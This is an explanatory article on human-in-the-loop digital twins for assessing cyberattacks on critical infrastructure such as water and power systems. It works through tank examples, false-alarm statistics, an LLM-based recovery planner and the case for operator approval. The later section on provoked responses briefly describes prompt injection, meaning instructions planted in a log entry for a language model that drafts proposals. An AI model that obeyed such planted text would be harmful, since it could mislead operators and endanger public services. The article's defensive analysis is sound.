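# Human-in-the-loop digital twins for assessing threats to critical infrastructure

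## What is a human-in-the-loop digital twin, and what is it for?

A digital twin is a computer model of a physical system that stays up to date with data from that system and simulates what the system may do next. Engineers build twins of engines, factories and power grids, mostly to run them better. When a grid, port or water system seems to be under attack, a twin can also simulate the effects of the attack and of each possible response before anyone acts on the real equipment. The result is a threat assessment, which estimates what is happening, how likely it is to be an attack, and what harm would follow. In a human-in-the-loop design, the software may also propose a response, but a person must approve it before it is carried out.

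Brucherseifer, Winter and colleagues, in *Digital Twin conceptual framework for improving critical infrastructure resilience* (2021), use the German government's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers structures and facilities whose failure could cause lasting supply shortages or seriously disrupt public safety. This includes energy, water, transport, communications, health, food, finance and public administration.

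A town's water pumping station might have two pumps that lift treated water into a hilltop tank, which supplies the houses below. Sensors measure pump speed, pressure and tank level, and small industrial computers read the sensors and switch the pumps on and off. These sensors and computers are operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The utility's email and billing run on ordinary information technology. Staff in a distant control room rarely see the pumps and instead watch the station through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. *LiDiTE* (2022), a framework for building infrastructure twins, describes a control-room operator as working mainly through the SCADA screen. A separate security centre, often with different staff, monitors logins, network traffic and malware alarms. "Operator" here means the person in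 either room who has the authority to run the infrastructure or its security, and to decide on a response.

### Why the two rooms need one picture

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, reconstructs the attack. The intruders appear to have got in more than six months earlier, through Word and Excel files attached to emails. They collected passwords, entered the control networks over the companies' own remote-access connections, and learned to operate three control systems. On the day of the attack, they locked the operators out of their workstations and opened the circuit breakers from the operators' own screens, taking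 at least 27 substations offline.

The intruders also tried to hinder the repair. They loaded malicious firmware onto the devices that carry commands to the substations, so that nobody could close the breakers remotely. They wiped workstations, flooded a call centre with thousands of calls and, at at least one company, set the backup power supply to fail. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, adds that the three attacks came within 30 minutes of each other. It is based on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations. The US team could not independently review the technical evidence, but the interviews agreed with the documents it found.

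SANS and E-ISAC stress that people, not malware, opened the breakers, using the control system's normal functions. In the control room, such an event can look like a colleague's switching or a fault. A security centre would have seen remote logins with genuine passwords, which happen every day. (The companies do not seem to have monitored their control networks continuously, so they probably lacked even this information.) Each observation has an innocent explanation on its own, but a remote login followed within minutes by breakers opening at many substations is much harder to explain innocently. The harm also depends on physical facts that a malware alarm does not include, such as which lines are dead and how soon a crew can reach them.

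A decade later the question came up again in Poland. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (CERT Polska, 2026), from the national computer emergency team, describes coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, against more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant with almost half a million customers. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attackers disrupted communications but did not stop electricity generation or heat supply. In August 2026 CERT Polska disclosed that a second heat and power plant had also been targeted that December. Staff would want to simulate whether a loss of communications will lead to a loss of heat.

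### Where the idea came from

*Preliminary Exploration on Digital Twin for Power Systems* (He, Ai and colleagues, 2019) traces the digital twin to a physical one in NASA's Apollo programme, which built at least two identical spacecraft and kept one on the ground. Crews trained on it before the flight. During the mission, engineers set it to match the flight data as closely as they could and tested alternatives on it to help astronauts in trouble. Aircraft makers had a similar rig, the Iron Bird, and over time replaced its hardware with virtual models. Michael Grieves usually gets the credit for the digital version, which Brucherseifer and colleagues date to 2002 and He and colleagues to 2003. The term reached the public through a NASA technology roadmap.

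He and his colleagues believed theirs was the first study to apply the idea to power systems. They kept the Apollo analogy, in which the grid corresponds to the spacecraft in flight, the twin to the craft on the ground, and the operators to the astronauts. Even in this early form, a person makes the decision.

Security researchers began working on digital twins at about the same time. *Towards Situational Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Suhail, Malik and colleagues, 2022) lists eight projects from 2018 to 2021 that built security twins from engineering specifications, for purposes ranging from detecting broken safety rules to locating an attack. It classes five as proofs of concept, three as frameworks and none as a deployment. European research projects, including PRAETORIAN and PRECINCT, then turned to linked infrastructures, where a power cut can stop the water pumps and the loss of water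 can close a hospital.

### Model, shadow and twin

The word has spread faster than the thing. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, found no common understanding of it and sorted the literature by how far each system was integrated with its physical counterpart. Later authors state their three categories in terms of automatic data flow:

- A digital model has no automatic data link to the plant. An engineer builds a simulation of the pumping station from its drawings and types in the tank level by hand.
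- A digital shadow receives data from the plant automatically and sends nothing back. The simulated tank rises and falls with the real one.
- A digital twin has automatic flows in both directions, so that a change in the virtual station also changes the real one.

By this test, Kritzinger and colleagues found many models and shadows but few twins. The term "twin" is still used loosely. Authors often present a shadow as a twin, according to *Toward Reproducibility of Digital Twin Research* (2024), and the review *Digital Twin* (2019) tabulates the level of integration that publications claim against the level they have. Sometimes the loose usage is deliberate. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) considers it highly unlikely, on cybersecurity grounds, that a twin could control the computing system it describes. It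 therefore presents a shadow but still uses the word "twin".

Human-in-the-loop systems are hard to classify in this scheme. If an operator reads a proposal on one screen and types the command into another, the return flow is manual. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which states the data-flow test in its strict form, would therefore classify the system as a digital shadow. *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a report by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, also treats two-way interaction as central, but it counts feedback through a human as well as automated feedback. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) similarly allows the output to return as recommendations, corrections or control.

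The wider definition fits practice better. In *Current Trends in Digital Twin Development, Maintenance, and Operation* (2023), an interview study, two interviewees said that some services need a person to turn the twin's output into action on the real system. Three had worked on twins with no direct connection to the real system, where people transferred the data by hand. But the wider definition also covers very different systems, so a reader who sees "digital twin" in a project description learns little without knowing which data go in, how often, and what comes back. The National Academies also report a common sentiment at their hearings that publicity about twins outweighs the evidence of success.

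### The loop, step by step

Suppose both pumps at the station stop one evening, and the security centre finds an unexplained remote login to the pump controller. The tank holds 1,200 cubic metres, and the town draws 300 an hour.

1. Measure. Sensors report pump state, pressure and tank level, and network monitors report logins and traffic. No person has to act.

2. Update the twin. Software adjusts the model until its state agrees with the readings. How closely the twin's behaviour matches the real system's, for a stated purpose, is its fidelity. The National Academies advise choosing the level that makes the twin fit for its purpose. A twin good enough to forecast the tank level may be useless for predicting a pressure surge in a pipe.

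3. Apply virtual stimulations. The software, or an analyst, feeds the twin synthetic inputs such as a simulated fault, an attack step or a proposed command. One run leaves both pumps off, and the tank is empty in four hours. Another restarts one pump at 200 cubic metres an hour. The tank then loses only 100 an hour and lasts for twelve.

4. Propose a response. The software compares the runs and recommends cutting the remote connection and running one pump from its local panel. A language model may help to draft this. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) accepts such models as an interface to manuals and maintenance records, provided that verified models and uncertainty estimates stand behind what they produce.

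5. Operator review. The operator approves the proposal, rejects it or asks for another run. An approval gate, a software check, blocks the action until an authorised operator approves it. The operator may know things the model lacks, for instance that a contractor was due to service the controller that evening. In *A Digital Twin to Improve Cyber-Social Impact* (2026), which describes a twin for industrial control systems, the human validates the AI's output, clears up ambiguities of context and answers for the final verdict in critical cases.

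6. Execution. Control software sends the approved commands, or a technician carries them out at the station.

7. Re-assessment. The operator judges the decision again in the light of new data, with the software's forecast alongside. If the tank is losing 150 cubic metres an hour and the forecast was 100, there may be a leak, or a false reading, and the approval rested on a wrong number. The loop then starts again.

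Brucherseifer and colleagues derive the need for the last step, re-assessment, from ordinary crisis management, where a threat develops in uncertain ways and a crisis team has to repeatedly analyze the risk and adjust its decisions. Re-assessment can also come earlier, when new readings arrive while a proposal is still waiting for approval.

### In the loop, on the loop, or out of it

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves, so the pump in the example stays off until the operator agrees to restart it. With a human on the loop, the system restarts the pump by itself while a person watches and can stop the restart. Under full automation, the system acts without approval, and nobody is assigned to watch each action. Real systems may use different modes for different actions, such as closing a network port and stopping a pump.

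*BALLAST* (2026), a design for defending industrial control systems, proposes full automation. It observes that twins in security mostly stay passive or diagnostic, and regards that as a missed opportunity. In its design, the twin's simulation, rather than a person as in the other designs, would certify that an automated countermeasure is safe before it reaches the plant. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* argues that manual approval of everything limits the speed of real-time operation, but that unrestricted execution is inappropriate while the model's validity is uncertain.

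"In the loop" means that an operator must approve an action before it happens, but it doesn't specify how carefully the operator must review it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, can make this approval a formality.

### Before an incident and during one

Many security twins are built for training or planning, not for use during a live attack. In its description of *CybWin*, a training and assessment platform, the Norwegian research institute IFE explains that security tests or exercises on working infrastructure could bring unacceptable risk. For planning, Gebhard and Tundis (2025) simulate cyber-physical threat scenarios on power systems to assess their resilience. This kind of work can be done without a live data link. Staff can pause a scenario and run it again, and a wrong answer loses them only a few hours.

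During an incident, the twin has to match the plant's current state, including any damage, and produce answers in time to be useful. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) shows one way to do this for computer networks, by copying the affected hosts and services into an isolated environment where responders can investigate the intrusion and try out recovery actions. Pumps and transformers are harder to copy, and their twins depend on a physical model and on sensor readings that the attacker may have tampered with. Brucherseifer and colleagues add that a crisis tool becomes part of the service it protects and must be as secure and resilient as the infrastructure.

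Shadow operation is a stage between training and emergency use, in which the system runs on live data but its recommendations have no effect on the plant. (It differs from a digital shadow, which is a kind of system rather than a way of using one.) Staff make decisions as before, and the utility can later compare what they did with what the software proposed.

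## How does the twin turn a suspected attack into a threat assessment?

A threat assessment often starts when a sensor reading differs from the twin's prediction. For example, a water tank has a floor area of 100 square metres. A pump delivers 120 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 80, so the tank should gain 40 cubic metres, or 0.4 metres of depth, every hour. At eight in the evening the level sensor reads 3.0 metres. The twin predicts 3.4 metres for nine o'clock, but at nine the sensor still reads 3.0.

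Engineers call the difference between a reading and its prediction the residual. Whether a residual of 0.4 metres matters depends on how much the sensor's readings normally vary. If the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, the residual is eight standard deviations. If the noise also follows a bell curve, chance alone would produce a residual that large about once in a million billion readings. This calculation assumes an exact prediction, but predictions are never exact. If each of the two flow meters has a typical error of 5%, the predicted level is uncertain by about 0.07 metres, and the residual shrinks to roughly four and a half standard deviations, which is still far too large to put down to chance.

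The security twin described by Suhail and colleagues includes a simpler check that tests whether each reading lies between a lower and an upper bound. That check would have missed the problem here, because a reading of 3.0 metres passes if the tank's level may be anywhere from 1 to 5 metres. The residual reveals the problem because it compares the reading with the level expected at nine o'clock.

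The software also has to update the twin, and there is a choice in how far to trust the new reading. A common method moves the prediction part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

The gain, K, lies between 0 and 1. With K at 0.25, the estimated level becomes 3.3 metres. A higher gain suits a better sensor or a rougher model. With K at 1, the software would copy the reading, and if the reading is false, every later forecast would start from the wrong level. When the gap is this large, it is safer to hold back the correction, flag the reading and run the twin from both levels.

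### What could explain the gap

The change in level is the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's area. Any of these terms could be wrong. The level reading may be false because the sensor has stuck or someone has falsified it. Water may be leaving through a leak at 40 cubic metres an hour. The pump may be delivering only 80 while its meter shows 120, or a fire crew may be drawing 40 from an unmetered hydrant. Each of these produces the same flat line at 3.0 metres.

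In this simplified example, the software runs the twin twice, once assuming a false reading and once assuming a leak. If the reading is false, the real level is 3.4 metres and rising, and the 5-metre-deep tank will overflow in 4 hours. An operator who believes this will want to stop the pump. But if there is a leak, the level is 3.0 metres and stays steady only because the pump is running. With the pump off, 80 cubic metres an hour still go to the town and 40 into the ground, so the level falls by 1.2 metres an hour and reaches its 1-metre minimum in 1 hour 40 minutes.

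The software can run each possible response against both explanations in the same way:

| Response | If the reading is false | If there is a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pump at 120 m³/h | Tank overflows in 4 hours | Level holds at 3.0 m |
| Stop the pump | Tank reaches its minimum in 3 hours | Tank reaches its minimum in 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Slow the pump to 80 m³/h | Level holds at 3.4 m | Tank reaches its minimum in 5 hours |

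If we rank the responses by their worst case, slowing the pump is best, because it leaves at least five hours before anything goes wrong. But the ranking changes if some outcomes are much more harmful than others. If an overflow only floods a field, while an empty tank leaves a hospital without water, it may be better to leave the pump alone, because then the tank doesn't run dry under either explanation.

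The twin shows what follows from each explanation, but it cannot determine which one is true, because both account for every number on the screen. Someone has to get new evidence, such as a reading from a second level sensor or a technician's measurement of the tank with a tape. The twin can help choose that evidence. If the pump keeps running, the level at ten o'clock should be 3.8 metres if the reading is false and 3.0 metres if there is a leak, so even a rough measurement would show which explanation is right.

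### Stimulation, simulation and emulation

Each of these runs is a virtual stimulation, with a leak, a false reading or a pump command as the input. Engineers who build training simulators for nuclear power plants have long used "stimulation" differently. In *Guidelines for upgrade and modernization of nuclear power plant training simulators* (2006), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes three ways to include a plant system in a simulator. Engineers can simulate a controller by modelling its behaviour, emulate it, typically by moving its own software onto the simulator's computers, or stimulate it by using the actual hardware and software installed in the plant.

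In the patent publication *A Stimulated Simulator for a Distributed Process Control System* (1999), a computer model of the plant sends artificial sensor signals to real controllers, which run their real software and send commands back to the model. The American Nuclear Society's 2009 simulator standard, as quoted in Nuclear News' *ANS Issues Clarification on ANSI/ANS-3.5-2009* (2010), similarly defines stimulated components as hardware or software that connects to the simulator's inputs and outputs and runs in parallel with it. The IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plant Simulators* (2021) still refers to "stimulated or emulated" control systems. In these simulators, a model stimulates real equipment, whereas in virtual stimulation an analyst or a program stimulates the model. Both practices use the word "stimulate", but that isn't evidence that one grew out of the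 other.

The difference between simulating and emulating an attack matters more during an incident. A simulated attack can be as simple as a rule that an intruder on one server has a 30% chance of reaching the next. A computer can run thousands of these simulations in seconds, but they cannot show whether a particular command would work. To find that out, staff need an emulation, where they run the attack tool or repair command on a copy of the server with the real operating system and services. Emulation takes longer to set up and run, but it exposes failures such as a missing file or a service that will not restart.

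Many twins combine emulation and simulation. *A Digital Twin to Improve Cyber-Social Impact* describes a twin that uses one program, Mininet, to emulate computers, switches and network links, and another, MiniCPS, to simulate the physical process and its controls. The twin's developers chose a simplified network over a faithful replica to keep the simulation manageable, and it runs on an ordinary workstation with 16 GB of memory. In one test, simulated ransomware encrypted 1,002 files in 0.16 seconds, but the files totaled only 16 kilobytes, so the time is little help in judging an attack on a real company.

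*Digital Twin-Enhanced Incident Response for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) adopts a widely cited division of security twins into three modes of operation:

- In replication mode, the twin copies the real system as closely as possible. Staff can record events and replay them, or compare a controller's current program with its specification.
- In simulation mode, the twin starts from the plant's measured state and the user changes something. The pump runs in the table above belong here.
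- In data-analysis mode, statistical models learn from past data what is normal and flag what is not. A model trained on a year of evenings could flag the flat line at 3.0 metres without knowing the size of the tank. It would have little to offer on a leak unlike any in its data.

### How likely is it to be an attack?

The residual shows that something is wrong, but not that somebody has attacked the station, because sensors can stick and pipes can burst on their own. Lo, Win and colleagues (2026), in *LOTL-hunter*, use network traffic to distinguish attacks from faults. ("LOTL" stands for "living off the land", which means attacking a system with the legitimate tools already on it, as the intruders in Ukraine did.) Their test process is a simulated robot gripper that moves boxes between conveyor belts. Changing its settings from an operator's screen or a diagnostic tool requires a write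 command to the controller, which leaves a trace on the network. When the gripper behaves abnormally, they suspect an attack if there is an unusual write command at the same time, and wear or a mechanical or electrical failure if there isn't.

The rule assumes that people rarely change the process by hand, which is truer of an automated production line than of a busy control room. It would also misclassify tampering with the tank's level sensor as equipment failure, because the attacker sends no write command to the pump controller. Lo and colleagues left sensor attacks out of their tests because the controller in their process automatically restored any sensor value they changed.

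The test attack had five steps, lasted about two and a half hours and drew on the operations of Sandworm, a group that has attacked Ukraine's energy system. For each minute, the software combines evidence from the physical process, the network and process alarms, then adds suspicious activity on the operators' workstations. If the process and network models disagree, the software compares their confidence levels. During the test, the twin lost its process data for 50 of 148 minutes, probably because of memory limits. In such gaps, the method relies mainly on network traffic.

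In earlier validation, the process model was 73% accurate and the network model 93%. But all 50 of the network model's test recordings contained attacks, so its score measures how many attacks it catches and gives almost no information about how often it would raise false alarms.

For a rare event, the false-alarm rate largely decides what an alarm is worth. Suppose that an attack is under way in one of every 10,000 intervals that the software assesses. The software detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal intervals, which sounds excellent. In a million intervals there are 100 with an attack, and the software flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones. Of 10,098 alarms, 99 are right. The same calculation as a formula, known as Bayes' rule, is:

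P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

Only about 1% of alarms therefore indicate a real attack. With hourly assessments, staff face a false alarm roughly every four days and a real attack about once in fourteen months. An alarm still raises the estimated probability of an attack about a hundredfold, which is a good reason to investigate but not to shut down a pumping station.

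Catching more attacks would barely make the alarm more reliable, since only 1% of alarms would be correct even with perfect detection. Reducing false alarms to one in 10,000 normal intervals would raise that share to about half. A second alarm of the same quality from an independent source would have the same effect, and a third would raise it to about 99%. This is why it helps to combine the control room's evidence with the security centre's.

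But the sources of evidence have to be independent. A contractor who services the pump can cause an unexpected login, an unusual write command and an odd tank level within the same few minutes. Software that counts these as three independent signs of an attack will assign a probability near 100% to an attack that isn't happening.

### Tracing the harm to other systems

An attack may do most of its harm to systems other than the one attacked. To estimate this harm, engineers add a map of dependencies to the twin, showing how much each system needs from the others and how long it can run without it. The software then simulates time in small steps, checking at each step whether every system still receives what it needs. If a system does not, the software draws down that system's reserve. When the reserve runs out, the software marks the system as failed, removes its output from everything that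 depends on it, and continues the simulation.

Suppose the tank also supplies a hospital that stores six hours of water and a heat and power plant that stores one. If there is a leak and the operator stops the pump, the tank reaches its minimum after 1 hour 40 minutes. The plant runs short of water after 2 hours 40 minutes and the hospital after 7 hours 40 minutes. If the plant also powers the pump, the utility can't refill the tank once the plant fails, even if it has repaired the leak. A simulation of the tank alone wouldn't show this, and would make stopping the pump look easy to reverse.

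*Digital Twin-Enhanced Incident Response for Cyber-Physical Systems* recommends that staff simulate the worst case in this way when they rate an incident's severity, to get more concrete evidence of cascading effects. The results depend heavily on the reserve times and the links between systems. If the hospital's tanks are half empty that evening, for example, its reserve will last three hours instead of six. Much of this information belongs to other organisations.

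A severity score is a substitute that takes less work. *A Digital Twin to Improve Cyber-Social Impact* extends the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. It adds a rating of none, low or high for the people and organisations affected, and another for how far the effects spread, and uses the higher of the two ratings. The score for an attack that floods a customer-support server with traffic rises from 7.5 to 8.2, and the score for an attack through a web page rises from 8.9 to 9.8.

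These increases don't show whether the method works, because adding another kind of harm to the formula is bound to raise scores. The ratings come from written criteria, not from a simulation of a city. Staff can use the scores to decide which incident to look at first, but not to predict when a hospital will run out of water.

### Planning a recovery with a twin

With the tank, staff have only a few possible responses, which a person could compare on paper. After an intrusion into several computers they have far more, because they must choose which machine to repair first and which commands to run on it. The planner in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, by Gao, Li and Hammar, handles these two choices separately. It simulates the attack to choose the order of repair, and emulates the servers to test the commands.

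The twin first works out how the attack might spread. A language model reads the security alerts ten times, each time listing the attacker's likely techniques, and the planner keeps only the techniques that appear in more than half of the lists. The software then tries these techniques repeatedly between the copied servers and counts how often they succeed. The result is an attack graph, a map in which each arrow between two servers shows the probability that the attacker gets from one to the other.

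The planner uses this graph to simulate different repair orders. Nobody knows for certain which servers the attacker controls, so the planner samples several possibilities and averages the results. Each order's score includes the repair time and a penalty for leaving important servers waiting, and lower scores are better. A server that connects two compromised parts of the network may come first because repairing it slows the attack's spread. Five servers can be repaired in 120 orders and ten in more than 3.6 million, so the planner tries only variations on its previous order.

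For the server at the top of the list, the language model proposes several commands and outlines how the repair would continue after each one. A full repair has six stages: contain the attack, assess it, preserve the evidence, remove the attacker, close the weakness and restore the service. The twin runs the commands and measures how long they take. The planner rules out any command that fails and picks the option that takes the least time. It then runs that option in the twin and uses the result to plan the next step.

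The language model is a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, small enough to run locally, so an organisation does not have to send its logs to an outside provider. Gao and colleagues trained it further on 68,000 incidents and responses. They then tested the planner on an office-style network of five servers for remote login, file sharing and web pages. The three test attacks compromised three, four and all five servers. They compared the planner with four general-purpose language models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) and two response systems from earlier research, IRCopilot and LLM-IR.

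In 50 runs, the planner fully recovered the network about 90% of the time. The general-purpose models stayed below 75% and the two earlier systems reached 50% to 65%, even though all six received the new planner's repair order. The planner's repairs also took 15.1% less time on average than those of the general-purpose models. When the two earlier systems chose the order themselves, their repairs took more than twice as long as the planner's. Choosing the right server first therefore seems to matter a good deal.

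The times cover only the execution of the repair commands. They exclude planning, the language model's running time and the checks in the twin, all of which a real organisation would have to wait for. A failed check adds more delay because the planner has to generate a new command and reset the twin. The results do not show how long recovery takes from the first alarm.

Gao and colleagues measured every method's recovery rate inside the same twin that their planner uses to check its commands, so a command that passes the check has already worked on the test system. A twin of a real network would differ from that network in places, and the planner would probably lose some of its advantage over the other methods.

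The planner also depends on a good guess about the attack, and Gao and colleagues name a wrong guess as a main limitation. In a separate test on published incident data, the model's predictions of reconnaissance (the attacker's early scouting) were all correct, but its predictions that the attacker had gained higher access rights were correct only 38% of the time. The tests included no pumps or breakers, so the planner never had to account for how restarting a computer would affect a physical process.

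### Using a twin with a playbook

Many organisations already have playbooks for incidents. These are flowcharts or lists of steps that reduce most decisions to yes-or-no questions, so that people make fewer mistakes under pressure. Gao and colleagues describe their planner as a dynamic playbook that writes its own steps. *Digital Twin-Enhanced Incident Response for Cyber-Physical Systems* is less radical. It keeps the playbook that staff know and looks for steps where a twin could help, using the six phases of incident response defined by SANS:

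| Phase | What a twin can do |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Train staff, and simulate attacks to find the systems that most need protection |
| Identification | Flag differences between expected and actual behaviour, and help to find their cause |
| Containment | Test a firewall rule or a shutdown before staff apply it |
| Eradication | Scan a copy of a system for malware, and try out a software update |
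| Recovery | Test restored systems before they return to service, then monitor them |
| Lessons learned | Replay the incident from saved copies and examine other decisions |

Staff choose which kind of twin to use for a step based on the kind of question they need to answer. A status question is about the system's present state. An associative question is about what tends to occur together, such as whether a leak in one place makes a pressure drop elsewhere more likely. An interventional question is about the effect of an action, such as whether opening the valves further to make up for the leak would maintain the pressure or use up the water. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if staff had acted differently. The last three types come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal reasoning.

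Past data can answer many associative questions, but interventional questions usually need a simulation because a utility's records will contain few evenings, if any, when someone stopped the pump during a leak.

The paper works through a playbook for an attack on a programmable logic controller, the kind of small industrial computer that would run the tank's pump. The playbook starts with an alert about an unauthorised connection. Normally an investigator would have to connect to the live controller and compare its program with a clean copy, which may require permission from operations staff. With twins, the investigator could compare two virtual controllers without connecting to the live one. One follows the original specification, and the other mirrors the real controller, including any malicious changes. A difference between them suggests tampering.

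Containment is riskier. Under the playbook, staff block the network address that the malicious traffic comes from, unless the machine there performs a critical function, in which case they call in operations staff. Blocking an address is routine in an office, but in a pumping station it might also cut the pump controller off from its level sensor. Depending on its program, the controller might then stop the pump or leave it running until the tank overflows. Staff can test the block in the twin to see which happens. This example is illustrative, and the paper reports no trial comparing how teams handled an incident with and without a twin.

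After the incident, the utility can use the twin to test other decisions, for example to see whether the town would have kept its water if the operator had slowed the pump at nine o'clock. To do this, the utility needs a copy of the twin saved at that moment, with the readings and forecasts the operator had. The same records can help the operator justify the decision.

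## Why should an operator decide?

In the tank example, the twin left the operator with two explanations and three possible responses. Software could instead rank the responses by their worst outcome and slow the pump within a second, while an operator might take fifteen minutes. Designers who leave the choice to an operator usually give some mix of four reasons, none of which holds everywhere. A wrong response can itself cut off a service, the operator can find out things that aren't in the twin's data, an attacker may provoke a harmful automatic response, and someone has to answer for the decision.

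### When the response does the damage

Many defences against an intruder work by switching something off. In an office, a false alarm that locks a laptop is usually just a nuisance that delays someone by an hour. At a pumping station, switching off the pump disrupts service to the town, which may have been the attacker's aim.

False alarms make this worse. The detector described earlier raises a false alarm about every four days, so software that stopped the pumps at every alarm would interrupt the supply almost 90 times a year, nearly always without cause. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency wrote with eight others, lists alarm errors as a risk because they could cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents, and because they distract operators, who may then make mistakes.

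This is a good argument against interrupting a service on weak evidence, but it doesn't establish that a person should make the decision. A more accurate detector or a gentler response, such as slowing the pump instead of stopping it, would also help. An operator can also reject a correct response. Suppose the software proposes ten wrong shutdowns and ten correct ones, and the operator rejects eight of the wrong ones and three of the correct ones. The review has prevented eight needless shutdowns and let three attacks continue. It does more good than harm only if an attack left to continue does less than about 2.7 times the harm of a needless shutdown. This ignores the delay to the seven correct shutdowns that the operator approved. Only experiments can show how well real operators do.

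### What an operator can find out

An operator can phone the contractor who was due that evening or send a technician to measure the tank, while the twin has only the data that someone has connected to it. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) describes similar advantages in other control rooms, based on a workshop with companies that run power grids and railways and with Portugal's air traffic service. When an AI system suggests a new timetable after a disruption, railway staff can check it against priorities and circumstances that aren't in the system. Grid engineers have to allow for accidents, protests and fires near the lines. They mostly work out solutions by hand and verify them in a simulator, with little help from automated assistants.

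This evidence shows how practitioners describe their work but does not compare decisions made with and without a person. Not everyone who runs a network thinks a person must approve every action. The same paper describes railway systems that would detect a problem, choose a new plan and carry it out automatically, while supervisors review the results and adjust the settings.

The operator's advantage also depends on having a source of information besides the twin. Someone who looks only at the twin's display has the same numbers as the software and less time to process them. A utility can give the twin more of the operator's outside information by connecting the maintenance calendar or fitting a second level sensor. The operator can still find out things nobody thought to enter, such as a fire crew drawing water from a hydrant, but this takes time and staff. If the alarm comes at three in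 the morning and the nearest technician is an hour away, the operator may know no more than the twin.

### Provoking an automatic response

Suppose the station's software stops the pump whenever the twin forecasts an overflow. An attacker can then cut off the town's water without controlling the pump, by making the level sensor report a nearly full tank. An automatic rule also reacts the same way every time, so an attacker who learns the rule can plan around it.

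CISA and its partners warn that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, models or software to produce wrong results or bypass safety measures. If a language model drafts the proposals, an attacker might try prompt injection, planting instructions in text that the model reads, such as a log entry.

A false level on the SCADA screen misleads the operator and the software equally, so the operator can stop this kind of attack only by checking something the attacker hasn't reached. An attacker can also prevent a defensive action by blocking the approval it needs. If a defensive action in Ukraine in 2015 had required approval from one of the locked workstations, nobody could have given it. A utility that relies on approval therefore needs a second way to get it, such as calling a technician at the station, and a safe setting for the equipment when nobody answers.

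### Who answers for the decision

An operator should decide because a person can be held accountable. After a town loses its water, a regulator, a court and the residents will want to know who stopped the pump and why. Software can log the decision, but it can't take responsibility for it or explain to a hospital why another site had priority. Mussi and colleagues report that grid companies already assign this responsibility by designating a lead operator in advance, for example by region, and that in air traffic control one supervisor or controller typically makes the final decision.

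But accountability doesn't require a person to approve each action. When a safety valve opens by itself, the engineer who chose its pressure setting can answer for it. A utility could hold a manager responsible for the rules its software follows in the same way. And an operator's approval means little if the operator has thirty seconds to decide, no way to check the proposal and a supervisor who expects a yes. The operator would then take the blame for a decision the software had in effect already made. For the accountability to be real, the operator needs enough time and information to judge the proposal, and the authority to refuse it.

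### Weighing the wait against a mistake

All four reasons favour waiting, but waiting has a cost too. A simple rule compares this cost with the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that an attack is under way, D the extra damage an attack would do during the wait, and F the cost of responding when there is no attack. Acting at once leads to a needless response with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Waiting for a check lets an attack continue with probability p, so its expected cost is pD. Immediate action is better when

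pD > (1 − p)F

or, rearranged, when p is greater than F / (D + F).

The threshold depends on the response, so the same alarm can justify one action and not another. Suppose that closing the pump controller's remote connection by mistake costs €200 in a contractor's lost time, while leaving it open for fifteen minutes during an attack adds €5,000 of damage. The software should then close the connection at once if the probability of an attack is above about 4%. If stopping the pump by mistake costs €20,000, and waiting fifteen minutes to stop it during an attack adds only €200 of damage, the threshold for stopping the pump is 99%. A single alarm from the earlier detector indicates a real attack about 1% of the time, so it justifies neither action. A second, independent alarm raises the probability to about half, which is high enough to close the connection but far too low to stop the pump.

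The threshold for stopping the pump is so high because the tank fills slowly. If someone has falsified the level reading, the tank still has a margin of 1.6 metres at nine o'clock, and a fifteen-minute visual check uses up 0.1 metres of it. If the cause is a leak, the level doesn't change during the check, though another 10 cubic metres of water escape. If the software instead stops the pump immediately when there is a leak, the tank loses 0.3 metres in the same fifteen minutes. The pump couldn't restore that water until someone repaired the leak, because at its present speed it only holds the level steady.

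The rule assumes that the check settles the question. A check that is often wrong, or that couldn't change the decision, isn't worth any delay. The rule also needs a value for p. Mussi and colleagues describe grid operators making a similar trade-off between an event's probability and its consequences, usually with probabilities from statistics on past events or from a forecasting model. Few utilities have been attacked often enough to compile such statistics, so it is easier to work out the threshold first and then ask whether the probability is clearly above or below it. If the threshold is 99%, for example, the decision is the same whether the probability is 5% or 50%.

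D also grows as time passes. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time the action takes. For an overloaded power line, the deadline comes when the line heats and expands so much that equipment disconnects it automatically. The tank would overflow at 1:00 a.m., so if a technician needs 40 minutes to reach the station and stop the pump by hand, the last time to decide is 12:20. The operator can keep collecting evidence until then with little harm, but after that even a correct decision comes too late.

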